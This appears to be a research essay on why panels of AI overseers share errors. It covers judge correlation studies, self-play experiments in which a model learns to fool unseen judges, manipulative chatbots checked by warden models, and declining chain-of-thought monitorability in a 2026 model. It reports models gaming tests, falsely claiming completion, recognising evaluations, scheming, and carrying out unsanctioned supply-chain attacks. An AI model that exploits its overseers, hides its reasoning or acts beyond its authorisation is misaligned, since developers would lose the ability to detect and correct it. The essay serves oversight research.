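Redundancy works well against wear, because three pumps rarely wear out at the same time. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* notes that this reasoning doesn't carry over directly to software, whose failures come from design mistakes. Three copies of a program contain the same mistakes, as do three pumps built from one faulty drawing. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

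Suppose each of three overseers misses 10% of bad outputs, and the panel accepts an output only if all three accept it. If their errors are independent, the panel misses 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of bad outputs. Now suppose that 5% of bad outputs fool all three, and that the overseers' other errors are independent. Each overseer still misses 10%, so testing them one at a time would not distinguish this case from the first. But the panel now misses just over 5% of bad outputs, about 50 times as many as before. Adding a fourth overseer with the same blind spot would not reduce that 5%.

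Training makes this worse. Of the bad outputs that get past the panel, 99.7% come from the shared 5%, so these earn nearly all the undeserved reward. If training raises them from 5% to 50% of bad outputs, the panel misses about half of all bad outputs, even though no overseer has changed. Training can also raise the 0.1% figure, since a model that learns a separate trick for each overseer can use all three in one answer.

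How the panel combines its scores affects how easily training produces an answer that fools all three overseers. If the reward is the average of the three scores, fooling one overseer is enough to raise it, so the model can learn the tricks one at a time. If all three must accept, a trick that fools one overseer brings no reward until the other two also accept. However, requiring unanimity also causes the panel to reject more good outputs. If each overseer wrongly rejects 5% of good outputs, independently of the others, the panel rejects about 14% of them.

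Some safety systems check for disagreement instead of taking a vote. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red if their results differed. This approach would suit oversight wherever a safe fallback exists, because a single dissenting overseer could stop an action. But it gives no protection when both programs make the same mistake, because their results then match.

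### Programs that failed together

Some engineers hoped to get independent failures by having separate teams write the same program, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two universities. Each student wrote a program to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on a million more.

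Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with only about 127 if they had failed independently, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Eight programs failed at once on two of the tests.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives a different answer in borderline cases because computers round numbers. At least two programmers overlooked one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs.

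Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be hard for everyone, and that ordinary testing may catch unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. If that applies to overseers, developers who carefully improve each one separately could end up with a panel whose remaining errors are mostly shared.

Supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and the researchers answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misstated what they did. The researchers had claimed only that the method might be less reliable than the assumption of independence implies, not that it was useless. Their evidence came from a single small program.

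Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the first 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with an expected 115. Many programs drew the wrong circle around a set of three points, and this mistake occurred across languages and agents from different companies.

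Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from every possible panel of three programs, and voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 per program to 131 per panel. The worst panel failed 419 tests, while the worst single program failed 10,469. About two thirds of the panels never failed, but the rest failed an average of about 416 tests, so nearly all of those were close to the maximum. Voting had removed the mistakes that only one program in a panel made, but not a mistake that at least two shared.

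This did little harm on random tests, because 419 failures in a million is about 0.04%. But an optimiser that gained from the panel's mistakes would look for inputs that cause them.

### How many judges a panel is worth

One can estimate how much independent evidence a panel provides from how often its members err together:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the judges always err together. The result, n_eff, is the number of independent judges that would provide as much evidence. In the invented example with a shared 5%, ρ is about 0.47, so the three overseers provide about as much evidence as one and a half independent ones.

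Measured values for language models are not much better. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to judge product labels, and together they were worth about 2.6 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1% of the test. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that ten judges were worth 3.51.

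Adding judges of the same kind soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent judges, n_eff, cannot exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the average correlation between judges. With the average correlation of 0.36 in *SynthAVE*, a thousand judges would be equivalent to fewer than 2.8 independent ones.

Choosing models from different developers helps only a little. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. By the formula, 21 judges would be equivalent to 1.8 independent ones at the higher correlation and 2.7 at the lower. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not eliminate shared errors.

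Panels can still be useful, and the one in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its individual judges. But these figures come from ordinary items, not ones selected to fool the judges, so they are best treated as an upper limit on how independent the judges will be when a panel is used as a source of reward.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found, in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, that more accurate language models make more similar mistakes. They compared the answers of 130 models on multiple-choice tests, using a measure of similarity that adjusts for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. They grouped the models by ability and compared each with models from other developers in its group.

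*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with different data. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, but accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

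Judges also favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge written answers without seeing the correct answers. A large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers to be right, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model had got 51% right and the small Qwen model 41%. All nine judges still showed this kind of bias after the researchers accounted for the judged models' accuracy.

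A panel of judges can improve even as their errors become more correlated, if the errors also become rarer. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of bad outputs and their errors have a correlation of 0.3. Then 3.7% of bad outputs get past both. If two newer judges each miss 5% with a correlation of 0.5, only 2.6% get past both. The new panel is better overall, but its second judge adds less, catching just under half of what the first misses, compared with 63% in the old panel.

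Both studies used models from 2025 or earlier and mostly multiple-choice questions, and neither shows that greater ability causes the similarity. Accurate models might make similar mistakes because they get only the hardest questions wrong. But Goel and colleagues found that similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty is probably not the main explanation.

### Training against one judge fools the others

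Researchers first combined overseers by having several reward models score each output. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) cites two such studies, Eisenstein et al. (2023) and Coste et al. (2024), and concludes that these ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Zhou's own experiment tested panels of language models.

Zhou used self-play, here meaning that a model judges its own answers and then trains on its verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, wrote four answers to each of 128 school arithmetic problems and marked each answer without seeing the correct one. Zhou then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to make the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones, and ran the process twice. Zhou used the correct answers to 1,319 other problems only to measure the results.

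The judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share of correct answers stayed near 0.20. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of the judge's approval, the pass rate did not inflate and the share of correct answers rose by three percentage points. So the judge's verdicts, not the training method, caused the inflation.

Zhou then gave the same answers to other judges, which had played no part in the training. They accepted these shares of the wrong answers:

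| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the model itself) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all of which must accept | 44% | 55% |

The panel did barely better than Llama alone. (These figures come from the run in which it did best. Over three runs, it accepted an average of 65% of the wrong answers after self-play.)

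If the three judges' errors had been independent, the panel would have accepted 47% of wrong answers instead of 55%, which would still make it nearly useless. More importantly, Qwen trained only on its own verdicts, yet whatever made the wrong answers more convincing to Qwen also made them more convincing to judges from two other families, Llama and Gemma.

In a smaller test, using the panel's verdict as the reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%, and accuracy did not improve. Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%. Keeping a judge out of training therefore did not protect it, because the model had learned to fool similar judges.

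### Why voting cannot remove a shared bias

Zhou also proves that, under certain assumptions, no monotone voting rule avoids this problem. A rule is monotone if an extra vote to accept can never cause the panel to reject. Unanimity, majority voting and nearly every other sensible rule are monotone.

The proof assumes that the judges respond to one shared signal s, such as how plausible an answer looks. Judge i accepts a wrong answer with probability qᵢ(s), which never falls as s rises. Apart from their common response to s, the judges err independently. Two results follow for any monotone rule that accepts when all the judges do:

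1. The more plausible wrong answers become, the more of them the panel accepts, or at best the number stays the same.
2. The panel accepts an answer with plausibility s at least as often as q₁(s) · q₂(s) · … · qₙ(s). If every judge is almost certain to accept such answers, the panel is too.

The reason is simple. A more plausible answer can only gain votes, and under a monotone rule more votes can only help it.

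Suppose 10% of wrong answers look convincing, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 1% of the rest. Each judge then accepts about 10% of wrong answers overall. If all three must accept an answer for it to pass, 7.3% of wrong answers pass, about 75 times the rate expected if the judges' errors were independent. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, 73% pass under that rule and 97% pass under a majority vote.

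The result is narrow. In this example, a panel of 50 judges that must be unanimous to accept an answer would accept only about 0.5% of the convincing wrong answers, because the judges still err independently apart from s. But if each judge accepts 97% of right answers, the panel would accept only about 22% of them.

The proof assumes that one signal moves all the judges in the same direction. Zhou found correlations of 0.29 to 0.38 between the judges' verdicts on wrong answers, which shows some dependence but not that a single signal explains it. The proof also doesn't apply if one member of the panel ignores plausibility, as a program that checks the answer by calculation does.

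### Committing to an answer first

The judges in this experiment were easy to fool even though they could have solved the problems themselves. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of them when allowed to reason. But telling it to work out the answer before scoring did not help much, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers in a sample from 128 problems. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer first, with the answer being judged still in view, and to accept only if the two matched. This reduced the false-positive rate to 1.2%.

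A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake, so its false-positive rate can't exceed its own error rate, which was about 7% for this judge. Its actual false-positive rate was 71.9%, which shows that it was not really working independently, even though its instructions told it to.

The remedy also worked during training. Zhou hid the answer from the judge, had it solve each problem itself, and rewarded the model only if the two answers matched. Across three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

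The main drawback of committing first is that the judge has to be able to do the task. In a programming test, a judge picked the best of 16 programs, and Zhou measured how much it overestimated the pass rate of its picks. Committing first reduced the overestimate from 38 to 23 percentage points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 for one with 1.7 billion, which usually got the problems wrong. The method also needs answers that can be compared exactly, which rules out essays and research plans. It is therefore least useful for work that the judge couldn't have done itself, which is the work that most needs scalable oversight.

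The study has other limitations. It is a single-author preprint, the models had at most 14 billion parameters, and most of the experiments used arithmetic. Zhou also deliberately suppressed the model's reasoning, which kept its accuracy near 20% and gave it many wrong answers to make convincing. In a single run with reasoning allowed, the model was about 84% accurate before self-play, and the judge's pass rate ended up only 9 points above the true accuracy. The judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers, but there were far fewer of them. When Zhou repeated the main experiment with a Gemma model, the pass rate became inflated in three of five runs.

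Different judges share errors even when the model's reasoning isn't suppressed. On programming problems that a small model attempted with its reasoning turned on, judges from two families all accepted the same wrong program 16% of the time, 2.4 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The model had not been trained against the judges.

### A model that warns the user

People can be part of a panel too. In *LLM Wardens* (2026), Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues tested whether a second AI model could protect people from a manipulative one. They asked 120 people to use a chatbot to help them make decisions, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In half the conversations, the chatbot had a hidden goal, such as steering the person towards a fund with high fees. Some participants had a "warden", a model that read the conversation and sent them private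 warnings but could not block the chatbot's messages.

The manipulative chatbot succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The reduction ranged from 45 percentage points for investing to 19 for hiring, where it was not statistically significant.

The warnings also did some harm. When the chatbot was honest, people with a warden made the appropriate decision 8.6 percentage points less often on average. In the hiring task, the warden often flagged a fair discussion of the candidates as manipulation. But the warden affected the manipulative chatbot four times as much as the honest one, whereas it would have affected both about equally if it had simply made people distrust everything.

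The protection probably came from the warden's different role, since it only had to notice the chatbot's attempt to persuade the user. It did not come from using another company's model, because the warden was Gemini 2.5 Flash and the chatbot was the more capable Gemini 3 Flash, both made by Google. In simulations with AI models in place of the users, even wardens much weaker than the chatbot reduced successful manipulation by an average of 21 percentage points.

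The chatbot was instructed to manipulate people but was not trained against the warden. Zhou's results suggest that such training could teach it to write messages that look harmless to both the warden and the user.

### What makes overseers independent

Zhou's judges came from different companies, but all of them read the same answer and decided whether it looked right. The model being trained controlled everything they saw. The judge that solved the problem on its own had evidence that the model couldn't influence, and this mattered far more than which company had built the judge.

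Developers who want independent overseers should therefore vary the evidence and the methods. One overseer might read a program while another runs it on tests that the model has never seen. A persuasive comment in the code could mislead the first overseer but would not make a broken program pass the tests. An interpretability tool could add evidence from the model's internal activations. Gleave and colleagues recommend this kind of mixture, such as interpretability combined with a search for inputs that make the model misbehave. Like the auditing tools in their isolation proposal, these checks are safer if the model can't practise on them.

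Different methods can still share a mistake if they depend on the same source. The programs that Ron and colleagues studied all came from one specification, and some failed where its wording was ambiguous. If developers misunderstand what a safe output looks like, they may build the same misunderstanding into the test suite, the instructions for the judge and the labels for the interpretability tool.

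Low correlation between overseers' errors on ordinary outputs is weak evidence that their errors will stay independent when a model is trained against them. A better test is to train a model against one overseer and see whether the others start to miss more of its bad outputs. Zhou's panel failed this test. A panel that passes might still fail against a model that trains on all the verdicts together and learns how to fool each overseer.

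In high-stakes settings, even a good test may not show that overseers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independent failures at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software requires. To show that a panel of overseers misses fewer than one bad output in a million, developers would need about three million tests without a failure, each using a bad output. Those outputs would also have to resemble what the overseen model will produce after training, which nobody knows in advance.

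## Whether robustness must come before transformative AI

Nobody can yet show that a group of overseers fails rarely enough for high-stakes work, so developers might want to solve adversarial robustness before they build transformative AI. Whether they must do so depends on what would go wrong if they didn't, not on which is likely to come first. Someone could be almost certain that transformative AI will arrive first and still find that acceptable, because they trust people to check the overseers or expect fault-tolerant designs to work.

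*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives probabilities for three cases, counting robustness as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

| When robustness arrives | Probability (March 2023) | What it means for oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Before transformative AI | 20% | People can mostly still check overseers while they remain exploitable |
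| After transformative AI | 45% | Developers must align the first transformative systems using exploitable overseers |
| Never | 35% | Even aligned systems remain open to manipulation |

The paper calls these probabilities subjective, and they predate most of the oversight experiments described in earlier sections. It gives an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive with robustness still unsolved. In that case, its figures imply a 56% chance (45 out of 80) that somebody would solve the problem later.

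The two dates are related. Gleave and colleagues consider the view that today's systems are so easy to fool because they only imitate intelligence. In that case, transformative AI is probably decades away, and many of these weaknesses may disappear by the time it arrives. People who expect transformative AI within a decade have less reason for hope, since the decade before 2023 brought only limited progress on robustness. People may therefore disagree about the 20% because they disagree about when transformative AI will arrive.

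### While people can still check

The first case is best for safety, but how much it helps depends on timing. A sudden insight years before transformative AI would give developers robust overseers from the start. If robustness instead improves gradually and arrives just before transformative AI, developers will spend years training models against exploitable overseers. People could still judge most of the work involved in that training, so they would have a chance to find the exploits themselves. Gleave and colleagues conclude that faster progress on robustness would help in this case but may not be essential.

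People could still miss a rare exploit. If a model exploits its overseer in one output out of 10,000 and people inspect 500 outputs, they have only about a 5% chance of seeing any exploit. Gleave and colleagues give the example of a model that disguises a single circuit in a large network, which an inspector could easily overlook.

If human checking makes the first case safe, robustness is needed by the time people can no longer check the work. That may be quite different from when transformative AI arrives. People already struggle to check some AI output, and they might still be able to check other work long after AI has transformed the economy.

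One reader of the FAR.AI post also doubted that transformative AI was the right dividing line. If the worry is that an AI system will seize control, the relevant date is when a system first becomes able to, which could be well before AI has automated most work, or never. Dangers such as crime and war may have no single date, because the stakes rise gradually.

### Aligning a system that can exploit its overseers

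In the second case, developers have to protect the system from outsiders while it is still vulnerable, a period Gleave and colleagues compare to childhood. Developers could train it on a network with no outside connection or restrict who may use it. Gleave and colleagues think this problem is challenging but solvable.

The harder problem is protecting the overseers from the system they oversee, which disconnecting the network can't do. This problem is the main reason to think robustness must come first.

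But the second case is hopeless only if no fault-tolerant design works. The designs in the previous two sections need something trustworthy, such as a safe starting model, an accurate measure of harm or a check that the model can't influence. Developers who have one of these for a task may not need a robust overseer for it, but those who have none do. They are most likely to have none when people can't judge the work.

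### Leaving the problem to more advanced AI

One argument for waiting is that robustness research could be better funded later. In 2023, few people were losing large sums of money because of weaknesses in AI systems. Once much of the world's output depends on these systems, robustness research could attract as much money as all of information security does today, or even as much as a country's defence budget. AI systems could also make the research cheaper by doing some of it.

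Attackers would benefit from the same developments. Gleave and colleagues therefore hope for defences that are hard to find but extremely hard to break once found. They cite cryptography as a precedent. For many decades, codebreakers defeated every cipher they seriously attacked. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, was broken in 1999, largely because its keys were too short. Experts still believe its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard of 2001, is secure in practice.

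This history shows that a long series of broken defences doesn't make defence hopeless. But cryptography has an advantage that machine learning may lack. Each extra bit in a key adds very little computation for the defender and doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The older standard used 56-bit keys and the newer one uses at least 128 bits, so trying every key takes at least 2^72 (about 4.7 sextillion) times as many attempts. In the experiments by Howe and colleagues, however, when a defender doubled their compute, the attacker needed less than twice as much compute as before.

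Cryptographers also know what a cipher has to do, which is to keep the message from anyone without the key. An overseer has to recognise good work, and nobody can define that exactly for every task. The overseer also has to accept work from the model that may exploit it, so it can't shut out a possible attacker the way a cipher shuts out anyone without the key.

The analogy is even less reassuring about timing, because a better cipher protects new messages but not those that an eavesdropper recorded under the old one. Similarly, a robust overseer that arrives late can judge new outputs correctly, but it doesn't change what existing models learned from its predecessors. Developers could retrain those models, unless one had already become powerful enough to prevent it.

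### Could the system repair itself?

Gleave and colleagues think an aligned system that is easy to exploit wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, especially if it could improve itself and fix the weakness. Gleave expected transformative systems to eventually become robust in this way, if the problem has a practical solution.

The possibility that AI systems could repair their own weaknesses is a good reason to worry less about weaknesses in the overseen model, but it doesn't help much with weaknesses in the overseer. Self-repair makes people safer only if the system is aligned, and if the overseers are exploitable, developers have only those overseers to establish that it is. A misaligned system would also have reason to repair itself, and would then be harder to test or control.

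Weaknesses in the overseen model can even be useful. Another reader suggested that testers might trick a vulnerable model into revealing that it had broken into a server. Gleave agreed that such weaknesses could help, though perhaps only briefly. It therefore makes sense to prioritize making overseers robust over making every model hard to exploit.

### "Cannot be exploited" and "nobody will exploit it"

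Another objection, from one reader, is that developers could meet the definition of "solved" by making sure that nobody tries to exploit their systems. At the extreme, an exploitable AI system that had taken over the world would count as robust because nobody could exploit it any more. The reader suspected that how important some people consider robustness research depends largely on whether they require that systems cannot be exploited or only that they will not be.

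A system with vulnerabilities can be safe enough from outside attackers for a while if nobody bothers to exploit them. Companies leave many security holes open because exploiting them isn't worth an attacker's effort. But a war or a jump in AI capabilities could raise the stakes and suddenly make many of those holes worth exploiting.

In training, there is no attacker to deter, so developers can rely on "nobody will" only if they have evidence that training won't produce the exploits, for example because they limit optimisation or keep correcting the overseer. The distinction is sound, but it gives little reassurance about an overseer that supplies the reward.

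### If robustness never comes

Attack and defence might keep improving together, so that the systems of 2040 resist the attacks of 2020 but not newer ones. The difficulties of the second case would then be permanent. Even a system with good intentions could be tricked into harming people, perhaps by a hostile government or another AI system.

Gleave and colleagues consider how such a world might remain peaceful. Fear of retaliation might deter the worst attacks, as it does with nuclear weapons, but attacks on AI systems would be cheaper to launch and harder to trace. AI systems might agree to modify themselves so that they couldn't attack each other, though this might be difficult to verify. One system might also get far enough ahead to defend itself against all the others, but that would concentrate power dangerously.

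The third case also shows how demanding it is to claim that robustness *must* come first, because if robustness is impossible, waiting for it means never building transformative AI. Someone who accepts both the claim and the 35% estimate should therefore think there is about a one-in-three chance that nobody should ever build it. This conclusion may be right, but Gleave and colleagues don't draw it.

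### Can AI systems do the research?

The case for waiting assumes that people can trust research done by AI systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, examines this assumption for alignment research in general. In the plan they consider, each generation of AI agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the new agents join the research and help assess their successors.

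Bowkis and colleagues argue that these estimates could be badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming. Some of the work has no clear criterion of success, and people judge it badly. One example is deciding how far the results of an experiment on one model apply to a much more capable one. Agents trained on people's approval will learn to satisfy these flawed judgements. They may also make mistakes that no human reviewer expects, such as giving a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

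Current models already make cruder errors. On impossible programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Many such errors are fairly easy to catch now, but Bowkis and colleagues expect they could become harder to catch as agents take on work that is harder to verify.

In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, but physicists abandoned the idea after experiments and a better theory. Alignment researchers can't rely on this process, because they might discover a mistaken safety assessment only after deploying a dangerous system.

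Shared assumptions can also make a set of correct results very misleading. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is scheming, and the model then passes ten tests. A model that isn't scheming always passes, while a scheming model has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about 0.02%.

Now suppose that all ten tests depend on the same assumption about how models behave, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming model passes every test. The chance that the model is scheming is then about 2.5%, a hundred times higher. Ten more tests that depend on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Researchers could rely on a few key studies instead, but if an agent selects the studies, the researchers have to trust its selection.

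Errors can also accumulate over generations. If each assessment has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a scheming successor, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten generations is about 40%. The scheming model would then help assess later models.

### Checking research on robustness

Using exploitable overseers to check research on making overseers robust is circular. If an AI system proposes a new defence and a fallible judge approves it, the defence may work or may only look good to that judge.

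But some of this research is easier to check than alignment research in general, because a successful attack can itself show that a weakness exists. If an AI system finds a way to beat a Go program, people can replay the game and count the score without trusting the system that found it. AI systems could therefore be very useful for finding weaknesses, even if nobody fully trusts them.

Verifying that no weaknesses remain is much harder. A system that reports no successful attacks may have missed some, or may have withheld them if it is misaligned. Even a successful attack can be hard to recognise when an overseer judges work that people can't. For example, if an attack persuades an overseer to approve a false proof, people learn nothing from it unless they can tell the proof is false.

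Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing oversight methods on tasks that experts can check but non-experts can't, and on finished research that the agents haven't seen. Researchers could test new defences for overseers in the same way. This would show whether a defence helps people judge work beyond their own ability, but only for work that some expert can judge. For work that no expert can judge, researchers would have to assume that the results carry over. Expecting AI to help with robustness is therefore more reasonable than expecting it to help with alignment as a whole, but its help is least reliable for the work that most needs scalable oversight.

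### What developers rely on in 2026

Developers already use AI systems as overseers without waiting for them to be robust. According to Jordan Taylor of the UK AI Security Institute, they have AI systems grade one another's work and increasingly use them to read other systems' chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers.

*Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) assessed whether this kind of monitoring will keep working, based on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, governments, charities and universities. It concluded that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that are likely to erode unless developers intervene, and that newer methods aren't ready to replace it.

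UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* reports that existing oversight methods largely work for today's models, partly because these models reason in readable text and have only a limited ability to game tests. It also describes more than 20 ways in which oversight could get worse. In one that is already visible, leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

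These findings weaken the optimism of the first case, which assumes that people can still catch exploits while overseers remain fragile. People could lose this ability before transformative AI arrives if the evidence available to them becomes less informative. The forecasts are uncertain, though. When the researchers call a problem "likely", they mean a 55–75% chance that it becomes as severe as they describe before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor also notes that they studied a weaker kind of oversight than scalable oversight, which would have to be robust enough to train superhuman systems.

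The experts disagreed about whether monitoring a model's actions and blocking or undoing suspicious ones would be enough. If so, developers can manage for longer without robust judges of the model's reasoning. Otherwise, they need stronger evidence that the model is aligned before they use it.

The report recommends that developers keep the most informative and fragile signals out of training and use them as independent checks. Gleave and colleagues proposed a similar isolation in 2023. Keeping these signals out of training makes sense even for someone unsure whether robustness must come first, because it preserves evidence that developers may be unable to recover later.

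### GPT-6 Astra's reduced monitorability

One of the predicted problems appeared a few months later in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The model card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with earlier models. This means Astra's chain of thought contains less incriminating information when the model misbehaves, according to the system card quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*. An overseer that reads the chain of thought can therefore miss more misbehavior, even if the overseer is unchanged.

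OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* acknowledges that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, so it shows more about the model's ability to do so than its inclination. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides its reasoning inside unrelated text, and it thinks the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

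OpenAI also calls Astra its most aligned model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. But UK AISI reported in September 2026 that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks that reach a target through software or services it depends on) more often than previous OpenAI models. Astra's good behaviour in OpenAI's test evidently doesn't extend to every situation.

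Even a real improvement in behaviour might not make up for weaker monitoring. Suppose a model's rate of serious misconduct falls from ten to five cases per million tasks, while the share its monitor misses rises from 10% to 40%. The number of undetected cases then doubles from one to two per million.

OpenAI said it would deploy the new model with additional chain-of-thought monitoring, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*. The extra monitoring could catch more misconduct, but it can't recover information the model never writes down.

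Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes concern about Astra's looped Transformers, which pass information through the same network layers repeatedly. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because models may eventually reason in ways that people can't read at all if other companies take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

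### Safety cases before and during training

Developers who go ahead without robust overseers can be asked to explain why this is safe. One way to do so is with a safety case, an idea that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. UK AISI used a broader definition in 2024 that also covers training.

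Training needs its own safety case because a flawed overseer can shape a model long before release. Models can also do harm before then. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its routine cybersecurity tests. In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack.

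A useful safety case for training would identify the overseer's known errors, explain what keeps training from exploiting them, and specify what evidence would stop the run. Developers would also need to keep it up to date. Taylor and colleagues want developers to state which properties their safety claims depend on and to forecast whether those properties will last. A case that relied on a readable chain of thought, for example, would need revision before developers applied it to a model like Astra.

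*All the lab's AI safety plans* compares the companies' 2025 plans, which already contained parts of this approach. Anthropic's plan called for an affirmative case that the company had identified the main risks from models with misaligned goals and reduced them to an acceptable level. Google DeepMind planned for bodies such as its AGI Safety Council to review and approve the company's response when a model reached an alert threshold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and a board committee.

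These arrangements leave the final decision to people, who can demand more evidence or refuse to continue. But the arrangements still need reliable overseers. If AI systems produce much of the evidence and make the same mistakes, even a careful council may approve an unsafe model.
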